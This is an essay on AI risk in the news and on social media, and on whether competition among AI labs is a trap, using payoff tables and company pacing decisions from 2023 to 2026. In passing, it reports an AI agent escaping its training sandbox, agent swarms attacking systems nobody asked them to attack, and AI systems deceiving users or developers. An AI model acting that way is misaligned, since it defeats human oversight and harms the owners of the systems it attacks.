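Most people never saw the talk, but they did come across news about AI. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The share containing language about danger, such as words for risk, crime or deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

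By these figures, the number of articles with such language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of that increase came from growth in coverage, since 842 articles at the old rate would have included 317 such articles. The share of sentences about danger that presented AI as the source roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this mainly to stories about particular abuses, such as fraud, and secondly to warnings that name no specific threat. They did not count articles that describe a race.

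*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news from many countries and found that about half of the articles concerned risks to society, while only 7 per cent concerned existential risk.

Existential risk is a minor theme on social media too. *Memes > Doom* analyses about 25,000 videos from 2026 on YouTube and TikTok, which together had more than two billion views. Its researchers transcribed the videos, used AI models to sort them by attitude and topic, checked samples by hand, and gave more weight to videos with more views. Videos that embrace AI outnumbered those that resist it by about three to one. Memes and visual effects were the largest group among the videos that embrace AI, followed by career and productivity advice. Of the videos that resist AI, 22 per cent were about the theft of artists' work, 19 per cent about deepfakes and misinformation, 13 per cent about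 lost jobs and 8 per cent about existential risk. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, videos about existential risk account for about 2 per cent of the views.

Many of the most popular videos about existential risk showed well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton giving their opinions. Elite arguments therefore reach ordinary viewers, but only in small amounts and usually in the elite's own words. The analysis has no separate category for the race, so a clip of Harris explaining it could be counted under jobs or existential risk. The figures also cover only what creators made, not what audiences thought of it. One reader of the analysis objected that a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints still counts as friendly to AI.

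### ChatGPT, the news and the AI Dilemma

The jump in worry between December 2022 and August 2023 could have come from people's own experience of ChatGPT, from the news, or from communicators like Harris. The most direct evidence on the first two is in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, by Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025). In August 2023 they asked 1,000 Americans whether AI might spread misinformation in the next presidential election, and 83 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. People who had used ChatGPT or similar tools were no more or less likely to be concerned than those who had not. The odds of concern were 28 per cent higher for each step up a seven-step scale of how often people came across news about AI. Television was clearly linked to concern, but podcasts and the other news sources were not.

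This is a correlation involving one narrow worry, and anxious people may seek out more news. But other evidence fits it. In Switzerland, far from Harris's main audience, acceptance of AI also fell between 2022 and 2023, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests news about chatbots' errors and biases as a likely cause. In the United States, concern rose by 16 points among people aged 50 and over and by 13 among those under 30, according to Pew Research Center, though the difference between the age groups may be due to chance. In the survey by Yan and colleagues, people who got their AI news from television also tended to be older. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use grew substantially after the summer of 2024, while overall concern stayed the same.

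The AI Dilemma talk must have had only a small direct effect on national opinion. A rise of 14 points among some 260 million American adults means about 36 million more people who were mainly concerned. The video of the talk had 3.4 million views worldwide after a year. Even if every view had come from a different American adult whom the video made more concerned than excited, it would explain just over one of the 14 points.

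Harris and Raskin could have had more influence indirectly. Their interview with Lester Holt aired on television, the medium most closely linked to concern, and journalists and officials who attended the private presentations may have passed the message on. No poll can separate that influence from the effects of GPT-4, the open letter and Hinton's resignation, which all came within the same few months. It is even harder to credit the messages of 2023 with the growth in awareness of extinction risk, since most of that growth came after April 2024. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the Center for AI Safety's statement the most successful extinction warning at getting attention, but argues that such warnings are unlikely to build a civil society movement.

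If Harris, Boeree and Schmachtenberger changed public understanding, the change should appear in how people explain the AI race, because many others were also warning about fraud, lost jobs and extinction. None of these surveys asked people to explain the race before March 2023. A well-designed survey could now measure how many Americans understand the argument, but not how many learned it in 2023.

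## Whether the AI race is a trap that no company can leave alone

Harris and Boeree told wide audiences that no AI company can slow down alone. This claim is about companies' incentives, and whether it is true depends partly on how dangerous AI is.

### Test or ship

Suppose two AI labs have each finished a new model and must choose between testing it for some months and shipping it now. If both test, each earns 3. If both ship, they split the market with unreliable products and each earns 1. If only one ships, it earns 5 and its rival earns 0.

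Harris and Boeree described a game that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories each choose whether to test or ship. If both test, each earns 3. If only one ships, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both ship, each earns 1. Shipping is better for each laboratory whatever its rival does, so both ship and earn 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by testing.

But the payoffs leave out the danger that the talks were about. Suppose each laboratory that ships adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and that the disaster would cost both laboratories an amount *L*. The chance is then 10 per cent if one ships and 20 per cent if both do. A laboratory can expect these payoffs:

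| | Rival tests | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 3 | −0.1*L* |
| **It ships** | 5 − 0.1*L* | 1 − 0.2*L* |

Shipping now adds 0.1*L* to the expected damage a laboratory suffers, whatever its rival does. But the laboratory also earns 2 more if the rival tests and 1 more if the rival ships.

- **If *L* is below 10**, the extra damage is less than 1, so shipping always pays and the laboratories are still in a prisoner's dilemma.
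- **If *L* is between 10 and 20**, each laboratory does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At 15, a lone shipper expects 3.5 and its rival −1.5, while two shippers expect −2 each. This is the game of chicken, in which each player hopes that the other will give way.
- **If *L* is above 20**, the extra damage is more than 2 and testing always pays. A company can leave the race alone, and would be foolish not to.

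Two people can therefore agree about the market but disagree about whether the laboratories are in a trap, because one puts the loss from a disaster at 5 and the other puts it at 50. They could also disagree about the 10 per cent, and no one can look up the right numbers. The dispute is about beliefs as well as structure.

*L* also counts only the laboratories' own losses. A company can lose no more than everything it has, but the rest of the world could lose far more in a disaster. If *L* is 8 and everybody else would lose 8,000, a laboratory still does better by shipping.

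### Grace's case against the arms race

Katja Grace, whose survey Harris had quoted, made the best-known argument against seeing the race as a trap in an article for TIME on 31 May 2023. Racing makes sense in a classic arms race because one side could get ahead and win. Grace argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so even someone completely selfish can lose by hurrying.

She listed several things someone would need to know before calling the situation an arms race, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one developer's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster.

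The last of these can change the game. Suppose a laboratory that tests while its rival ships loses 5 instead of getting 0, perhaps because its investors and best engineers leave. Matching a rival that ships now gains the laboratory 6, so it is better off shipping as long as *L* is below 60. Shipping against a rival that tests is still worthwhile only if *L* is below 20. Between 20 and 60, each laboratory does best by doing whatever the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game. If both are shipping, either would be worse off if it stopped alone, as Harris said. But neither gains by shipping if both are testing, so they can switch to testing together once each is sure the other will do the same.

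Grace compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, which she thought was a better comparison than an arms race. Everyone could reach the shore by walking carefully. One person sees that sprinting might break the ice, but thinks that Bob might sprint anyway and that they could do it more carefully than him.

Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 because people kept telling her that the companies obviously *were* racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she answers that people can race even when the incentives don't reward it. She compares them to chess champions who play chess fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a mistake. Her new analogy for the AI race is cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

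Grace's argument shows that speed alone, Harris's main evidence in March 2023, cannot establish that the companies are in a trap. They may still not be free to stop, depending on how much a disaster would harm them and how likely they think one is.

### Leaders who discount the danger

Defenders of the race argument can reply that the people in charge act on their own estimates of the danger, and that they may underestimate it, as the sprinter on the ice does in Grace's example.

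Suppose *L* is 30, so two laboratories with accurate beliefs would both test. Each leader, however, thinks that their own company is careful and adds only a 2 per cent chance of disaster, while the rival adds 10. Each therefore expects shipping to add a loss of only 0.6, which is less than the gain from shipping whether the rival ships or tests, so both ship. If the true figure is 10 per cent each, each laboratory's expected payoff is −5, compared with 3 if both had tested. The trap in this example depends on the leaders' overconfidence as well as the structure of the race.

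Amodei (2026), the leader of Anthropic, says something close to this about his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He may be right, but if the head of every laboratory believes this, each will think the danger comes mainly from the others.

Leaders may also see the danger but expect their rivals to ignore it. If they think disaster will come whatever their own company does, they may conclude that releasing its products adds no risk and that they may as well make money. In 2025, Harris attributed nearly this attitude to some executives. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that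 governments, too, could tolerate catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind.

A company that believes in the danger can stop, but stopping may not make anyone much safer. Fudan University summarises a report which found that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The popular argument conflates the claim that a company cannot leave the race without ruining itself with the claim that it cannot end the race by leaving. The second claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only one capable rival to carry on.

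### One name for several games

The word "Moloch" covers all of these games and some others. People sometimes object that it therefore explains less than it seems to, because different games have different remedies. Scott Alexander's examples support the objection. His factory owner is in a prisoner's dilemma. The people who give themselves electric shocks are in something closer to an assurance game, since nobody would go back to the shocks once everyone had stopped. His rats are subject to selection rather than making choices, since those that give up art leave more offspring.

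AI development could involve any of these.

| Situation | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Shipping pays whatever the rival does | A rule with penalties larger than the gain from cheating |
| Chicken | Each company wants the other to hold back | A rule that binds both, so that neither gains by committing first |
| Assurance game | Each company copies the other | Proof that the other is also being careful |
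| Selection | Investors and staff move to the less careful companies | Rules that cover newcomers as well as today's leaders |
| Harm to outsiders | The companies do well and other people pay | Legal liability for the damage |

The last row does not describe a trap for the companies. Grace noted that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, though it matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved.

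The name does describe something the first four rows share, which is that good intentions are not enough. But anyone who recommends a remedy has to say which game they mean. Boeree's "race to the top", for example, has a good chance of working if the companies are in an assurance game and a poor one if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the companies have done

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, companies would likely weaken their safety promises when rivals don't match them, ask for rules that bind everyone, and hold back only a little on their own. If speed is largely a choice, a company would likely be able to slow down without losing too much, and would do so when it became more worried about the risks.

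Two leading AI companies have loosened their safety commitments, as we would expect if the race were a trap. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety requirements, saying that it might adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures were not ready for them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors continued. But a company that simply wanted to go faster could have given the same reason, so these changes don't prove that the race is a trap.

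The companies and their staff have also asked for common rules. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments had to set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, staff of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

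A leading AI company has gone further, saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes the statement and notes that it covers the company's most lucrative products. If the company means it, it is in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma it would do best to keep going while the others paused.

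Requests for rules are easy to make, however, and they can serve a company that is already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

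Choice explains Karpf's example better than a trap does, though not completely. Rivals can't force a company to go public, but a company that needs vast sums for computers may fall behind if it doesn't raise the money.

Each company has also held back on its own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was training it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

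Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development in the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He came to support it because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's view had also changed. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote the remark that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood how serious the stakes are.

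The companies slowed down somewhat after their estimates of the danger rose, even though competition had not eased. This is good evidence for Grace's view that beliefs matter. In the worked game, a laboratory that comes to expect more damage from shipping will start to test, even if its commercial payoffs stay the same.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and the company's protection against theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic may have given up about half of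 it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

The six-week delay is evidence against the strongest version of the trap, in which no company can hold back at all. It does not show that a company could stop for a year, and nobody will know how far the delay set the company back until competitors have had time to take advantage of it.

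Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had previously called for 60 days, and that he acknowledged the difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, before self-improving AI reaches a critical level, so the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

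The gap between 14 and 60 days may be the best clue to how strong the competitive pressure is. A company that thinks 60 days is right but adopts 14 on its own is acting as if it were partly trapped, taking as much of the precaution as it can under competition. But Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so some of the gap may just be caution about an untried rule.

He gives two reasons for not stopping altogether, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The first reason, infeasibility, is the trap. He also thinks that AI has great benefits, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. If so, Anthropic is in the race at least partly because its leaders think racing carefully is better than not racing.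 Executives who believe they have no choice may behave the same as those who believe racing is right until the evidence of danger gets worse.

### Agreed limits

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed to their competitors that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for deliberate choices about what kind of world to build, but says that building smarter AI is still imperative. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Like the AI Dilemma talk, OpenAI argued that all laboratories had to follow the same rules, or the careful ones would be left behind.

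The yardstick they suggest is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward the week before. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he recognised that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. Publishing scores may also lead companies to take more risks, as teams in the Oxford model of 2013 sometimes do when they can see one another's strength.

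Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own scores and said he was eager to work on shared measures. A company that expected to gain by cheating might have stayed silent and studied OpenAI's figures, so the exchange looks more like an assurance game in which two players are testing whether they can trust each other. So far, the two companies have exchanged information but have not agreed to slow down.

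Kaplan also thought that a limit on perplexity would work poorly by itself. Companies measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The limit would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the most capable open weight models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially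 once a cap gave companies a new reason to look for other improvements. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, competition would push them to look hard for those improvements.

Antitrust law may also make AI companies afraid to discuss leaving the race together, even if they are free to do so. According to Lawfare, they fear that American regulators will treat cooperation between competitors as a violation, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei, too, says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

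China is a harder problem, because an American law cannot bind a Chinese laboratory. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If he is right, American companies could slow down together by a few months and stay ahead, but a much longer pause would need an agreement with China. Some experts quoted by Fortune suggest a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which both sides accept limits and verification.

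OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Reliable checks would be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company also needs to fear a penalty. Anthropic has already begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but as Karpf points out, banks listen to their supervisors because a government can punish them.

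## Whether describing a race slows it or speeds it up

In an assurance game, changing what an AI company expects its rivals to do can change how it behaves, just as rules and penalties can. Telling the companies that everybody is racing may help start the race, while persuading them that racing would be a disaster may help prevent it. Harris, Raskin and Boeree gave their audiences both messages at once.

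Describing a race can slow it by making laboratories more afraid of a disaster, or speed it up by convincing them that their rivals will ship. In the earlier example, a laboratory loses 5 if it tests while its rival ships. If *p* is the chance that the rival will ship, testing is the better choice only when the loss from a disaster, *L*, is above 20 + 40*p*. If a laboratory's leaders put *L* at 30 and *p* at 20 per cent, the threshold is 28, so they test. A persuasive talk about the AI race then raises their estimate of *L* to 40 and of *p* to 60 per cent. The threshold is now 44, so they ship, even though they expect a disaster to be worse than they did before.

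### Agreement through shared fear

Raskin set out the hopeful view in *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale interview. He said the fear of "all of us losing" has to become greater than the fear of "me losing to you". He wants the danger to become common knowledge, so that all sides know about it and know that the others know. A government that is privately afraid has no reason to expect restraint from its rivals unless it knows that they are afraid too, in which case it can expect them to keep an agreement out of self-interest.

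He thinks few officials have got that far. He told a United Nations audience about AI systems that had deceived their users or developers, then asked who already knew the examples. Two or three people out of 100 or 200 raised their hands. He also argued that people who call the race inevitable help make it inevitable, because nobody then tries to stop it.

He cited bans on social media for children as evidence that opinion can shift quickly. Australia acted first, and by his count a quarter of the world's population now lives in countries that have followed or promised to. But a country gives up little by keeping its children off social media, even if no other country does the same. So although the bans are good evidence that one government can embolden others, they are poor evidence that rivals can stop racing each other.

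### Race talk as a cause

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. They warned of developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and of a greater chance of conflict. Inaccurate talk of a race has a Cold War precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The gap turned out to favour the United States, but his administration still built up a force of about a thousand new long-range missiles.

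China may be a similar case. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, argues that American politicians have misread Chinese policy. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading useful applications through industry and does not mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one large project. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with the article's author on the underlying research, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

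The warning applies less well to companies. Satya Nadella had announced a race before Harris and Raskin gave their San Francisco talk, so Microsoft and Google learned little about each other from it. The risk is greater when a speaker describes a race with a foreign government whose intentions are unclear.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that people race because they think others are racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Every unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on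 the group.

The researchers found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, although they had predicted that people facing a higher maximum would play more safely. The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the other player had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, so somebody should repeat it. The players also saw what their rivals had done, whereas a politician who hears that China is racing has to rely on someone else's account.

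### Races to be won

Many people accept that no one can quit the race on their own and conclude that their side must win it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and leading accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible), wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power supply. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, according to Transformer.

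If a rival will not agree to stop, getting ahead may be the least bad choice left, even if the race is a trap, as Harris says. The disagreement is about whether an agreement with China is possible, and whether losing the race would be worse than an accident while trying to win it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman add that a race raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and that victory could undermine liberal democracy at home. This is a powerful reply to Aschenbrenner, who assumes that superintelligence would give such a military advantage, but a weaker one to someone who expects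 AI to be more like electricity, with large but gradual benefits for whoever adopts it well.

People who accept that nations are racing on AI can also support regulation. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that safeguards help the United States win, because China can order its people to use AI, while Americans will use it widely only if they trust it.

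### Whether blaming the race excuses the racers

The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers objected to the 2023 pause letter on different grounds. In their statement, which Mitchell quotes in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, they said that language about powerful digital minds "misattributes agency". They argued that the builders should be held accountable, and wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and model designs.

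They objected to talk of AI as if it were a person, but the objection also applies to talk of Moloch. Blaming a system may make a named executive seem blameless. Raskin told a story that illustrates the danger. After a screening of *The AI Doc*, a woman who coaches the head of a major AI company said that her client had asked her, "Well, what can I do? I'm just one person." Raskin first responded that someone who runs one of these companies could do a lot. He then said that the answer lay in what people do together, which the executive might find comforting.

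Competition may explain why a company releases a model a month early, without necessarily excusing it, but it does not explain why anyone would fight a rule that binds all competitors, since such a rule would relieve the pressure to rush. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before release. Andreessen's firm paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed it, though his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Anyone who takes the race argument seriously should judge companies more harshly for this kind of lobbying than for rushing releases.

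The charge fits Harris and Raskin only in part, because they named companies and asked for legal liability. It fits some academic work better. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of large technology companies.

### What "The Day After" changed

Raskin's main historical example is still the 1983 film about nuclear war. He told Masters of Scale that Ronald Reagan became depressed after watching it, and that the shared understanding it produced allowed for the "Reykjavik accords" and deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

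Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded both that there must never be a nuclear war and that America must do all it could to have a deterrent. Within days of the broadcast, new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks about them. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev left their 1986 Reykjavik summit without an agreement, although it prepared the way for the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. Soviet television did not show the film until 1987, so the idea that both countries had watched it cannot explain what happened at the summit.

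Scholars disagree about how much the film mattered. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that Reagan began to seek better relations with Moscow in the winter of 1983–84, before Gorbachev came to power. She gives some of the credit to the film, along with a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans and a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces Reagan's hatred of the weapons to long before the film. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the mass movement against nuclear weapons, as Sifry did when he criticised the AI Dilemma talk. The film probably strengthened feelings Reagan already had, which is a much smaller effect than Raskin claimed.

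Even if the film had changed everything, governments would find AI harder to control than missiles.

| | Intermediate-range missiles in 1987 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Two governments | Several governments and many companies |
| What inspectors can count | Missiles, launchers and bases | Chips and large data centres, but not copies of a model or better training methods |
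| Civilian use | None | The same model can write business software or break into computers |
| Evidence of the danger | Two destroyed cities and decades of tests | Smaller incidents, experiments and forecasts |

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Chips are the most promising item in the table, because few companies can make the best ones and a data centre holding many thousands of them is hard to hide.

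### Tests of wording

Researchers have tested some of this language on the public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, describes an experiment in which Americans read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

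Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It cut agreement with spending more on military AI by 27 per cent, but it did not significantly raise support for cooperation with China. The patriotic article changed little. This is mildly encouraging for Harris and Raskin, since a warning about a race did not make people more eager to compete. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show how hearing about a race compares with not hearing about one.

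A prompt about losing to China had the opposite effect in a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group. Before the prompt, 19 per cent of Americans preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66 per cent preferred limits. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 per cent wanted development as fast as possible and 50 per cent wanted limits. The poll had no control group, and people who are asked the same question twice may think they are expected to change their answer. Still, a shift of 14 points is large. Limits remained more popular, as they were among the voters Swartz reported on, who had to choose between strict rules and a lead over China.

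People who worry about China may still support cooperation. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to run very capable AI. People more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the American government or private firms. Yet of those who chose a named option, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of focus groups, reports that some conservative men feared American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, as Harris would want.

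The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, are less keen on international regulation of AI than others. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Politicians may not need to hear about a race to pay attention to AI. In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) report emailing all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Stories about AI, such as growing competition with China or a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with basic information about the organisation that sent the email. Emails about competition did as well as emails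 about ethics. The experiment measured clicks and webinar registrations, which are weak evidence of how legislators would vote.

### Washington and London

The American government adopted the language of winning in July 2025, when it published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and, as RAND notes, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. It aims to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres and expand the use of AI in government, especially the military.

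American fear of losing an AI race predates Harris and Raskin's warnings. Transformer dates it to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch. By 2018, Mark Zuckerberg was warning senators about Chinese competitors.

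Politicians have used the phrase "the race" to support opposite policies, so the phrase alone probably does little to determine policy. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to keep China from reaching AGI first, while David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Representative Moore of Utah, a Republican, who worried that people kept repeating the phrase without a strategy to go with it.

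Describing AI as a race may do more harm abroad. An American researcher at an AI conference in Shanghai heard a Chinese participant complain that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that the arms race rationale weakens momentum for international coordination. One conference remark is weak evidence, but it describes the process that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, in which one country's race rhetoric strengthens those in the other country who want to race.

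In mid-2026, when Andy Burnham was about to become Britain's prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. By 30 November it had become one. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office as "We need to draw a line in the sand", Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

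This is close to what Raskin hopes for, because it starts from a danger all countries share. It is also much weaker than the global ban on superintelligent AI that a PoliticsHome opinion article urged on Burnham's government in the summer. Disclosure and independent checks could show countries what their rivals are doing, which would be enough in an assurance game. The four themes do not include a limit on speed or a penalty for cheating.

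### Warnings that inspired builders

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who warn about powerful AI have repeatedly caused others to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, citing safety concerns. Landau-Taylor says that when he asked two leading rationalists in 2013 whether their campaign might speed up AI, both agreed it might.

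He expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. He thinks an official who becomes convinced that AI is the key to the future will pay the military to develop it rather than stop it through regulation. Mitchell mentions a commercial version of the same problem, in which fear of AI can help the companies that sell it because customers conclude that such a powerful product must be worth having.

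The history is a serious embarrassment for the people who gave the warnings, but what would have happened without the warnings is harder to know. Google was already investing heavily in neural networks before OpenAI existed, so the warnings may have changed who led AI development more than whether it happened. OpenAI's founders also took up the claim that AI would be enormously powerful, which is different from the claim that competition makes it dangerous. The two claims are not completely separate, though, because worry about DeepMind's lead was one reason they founded OpenAI.

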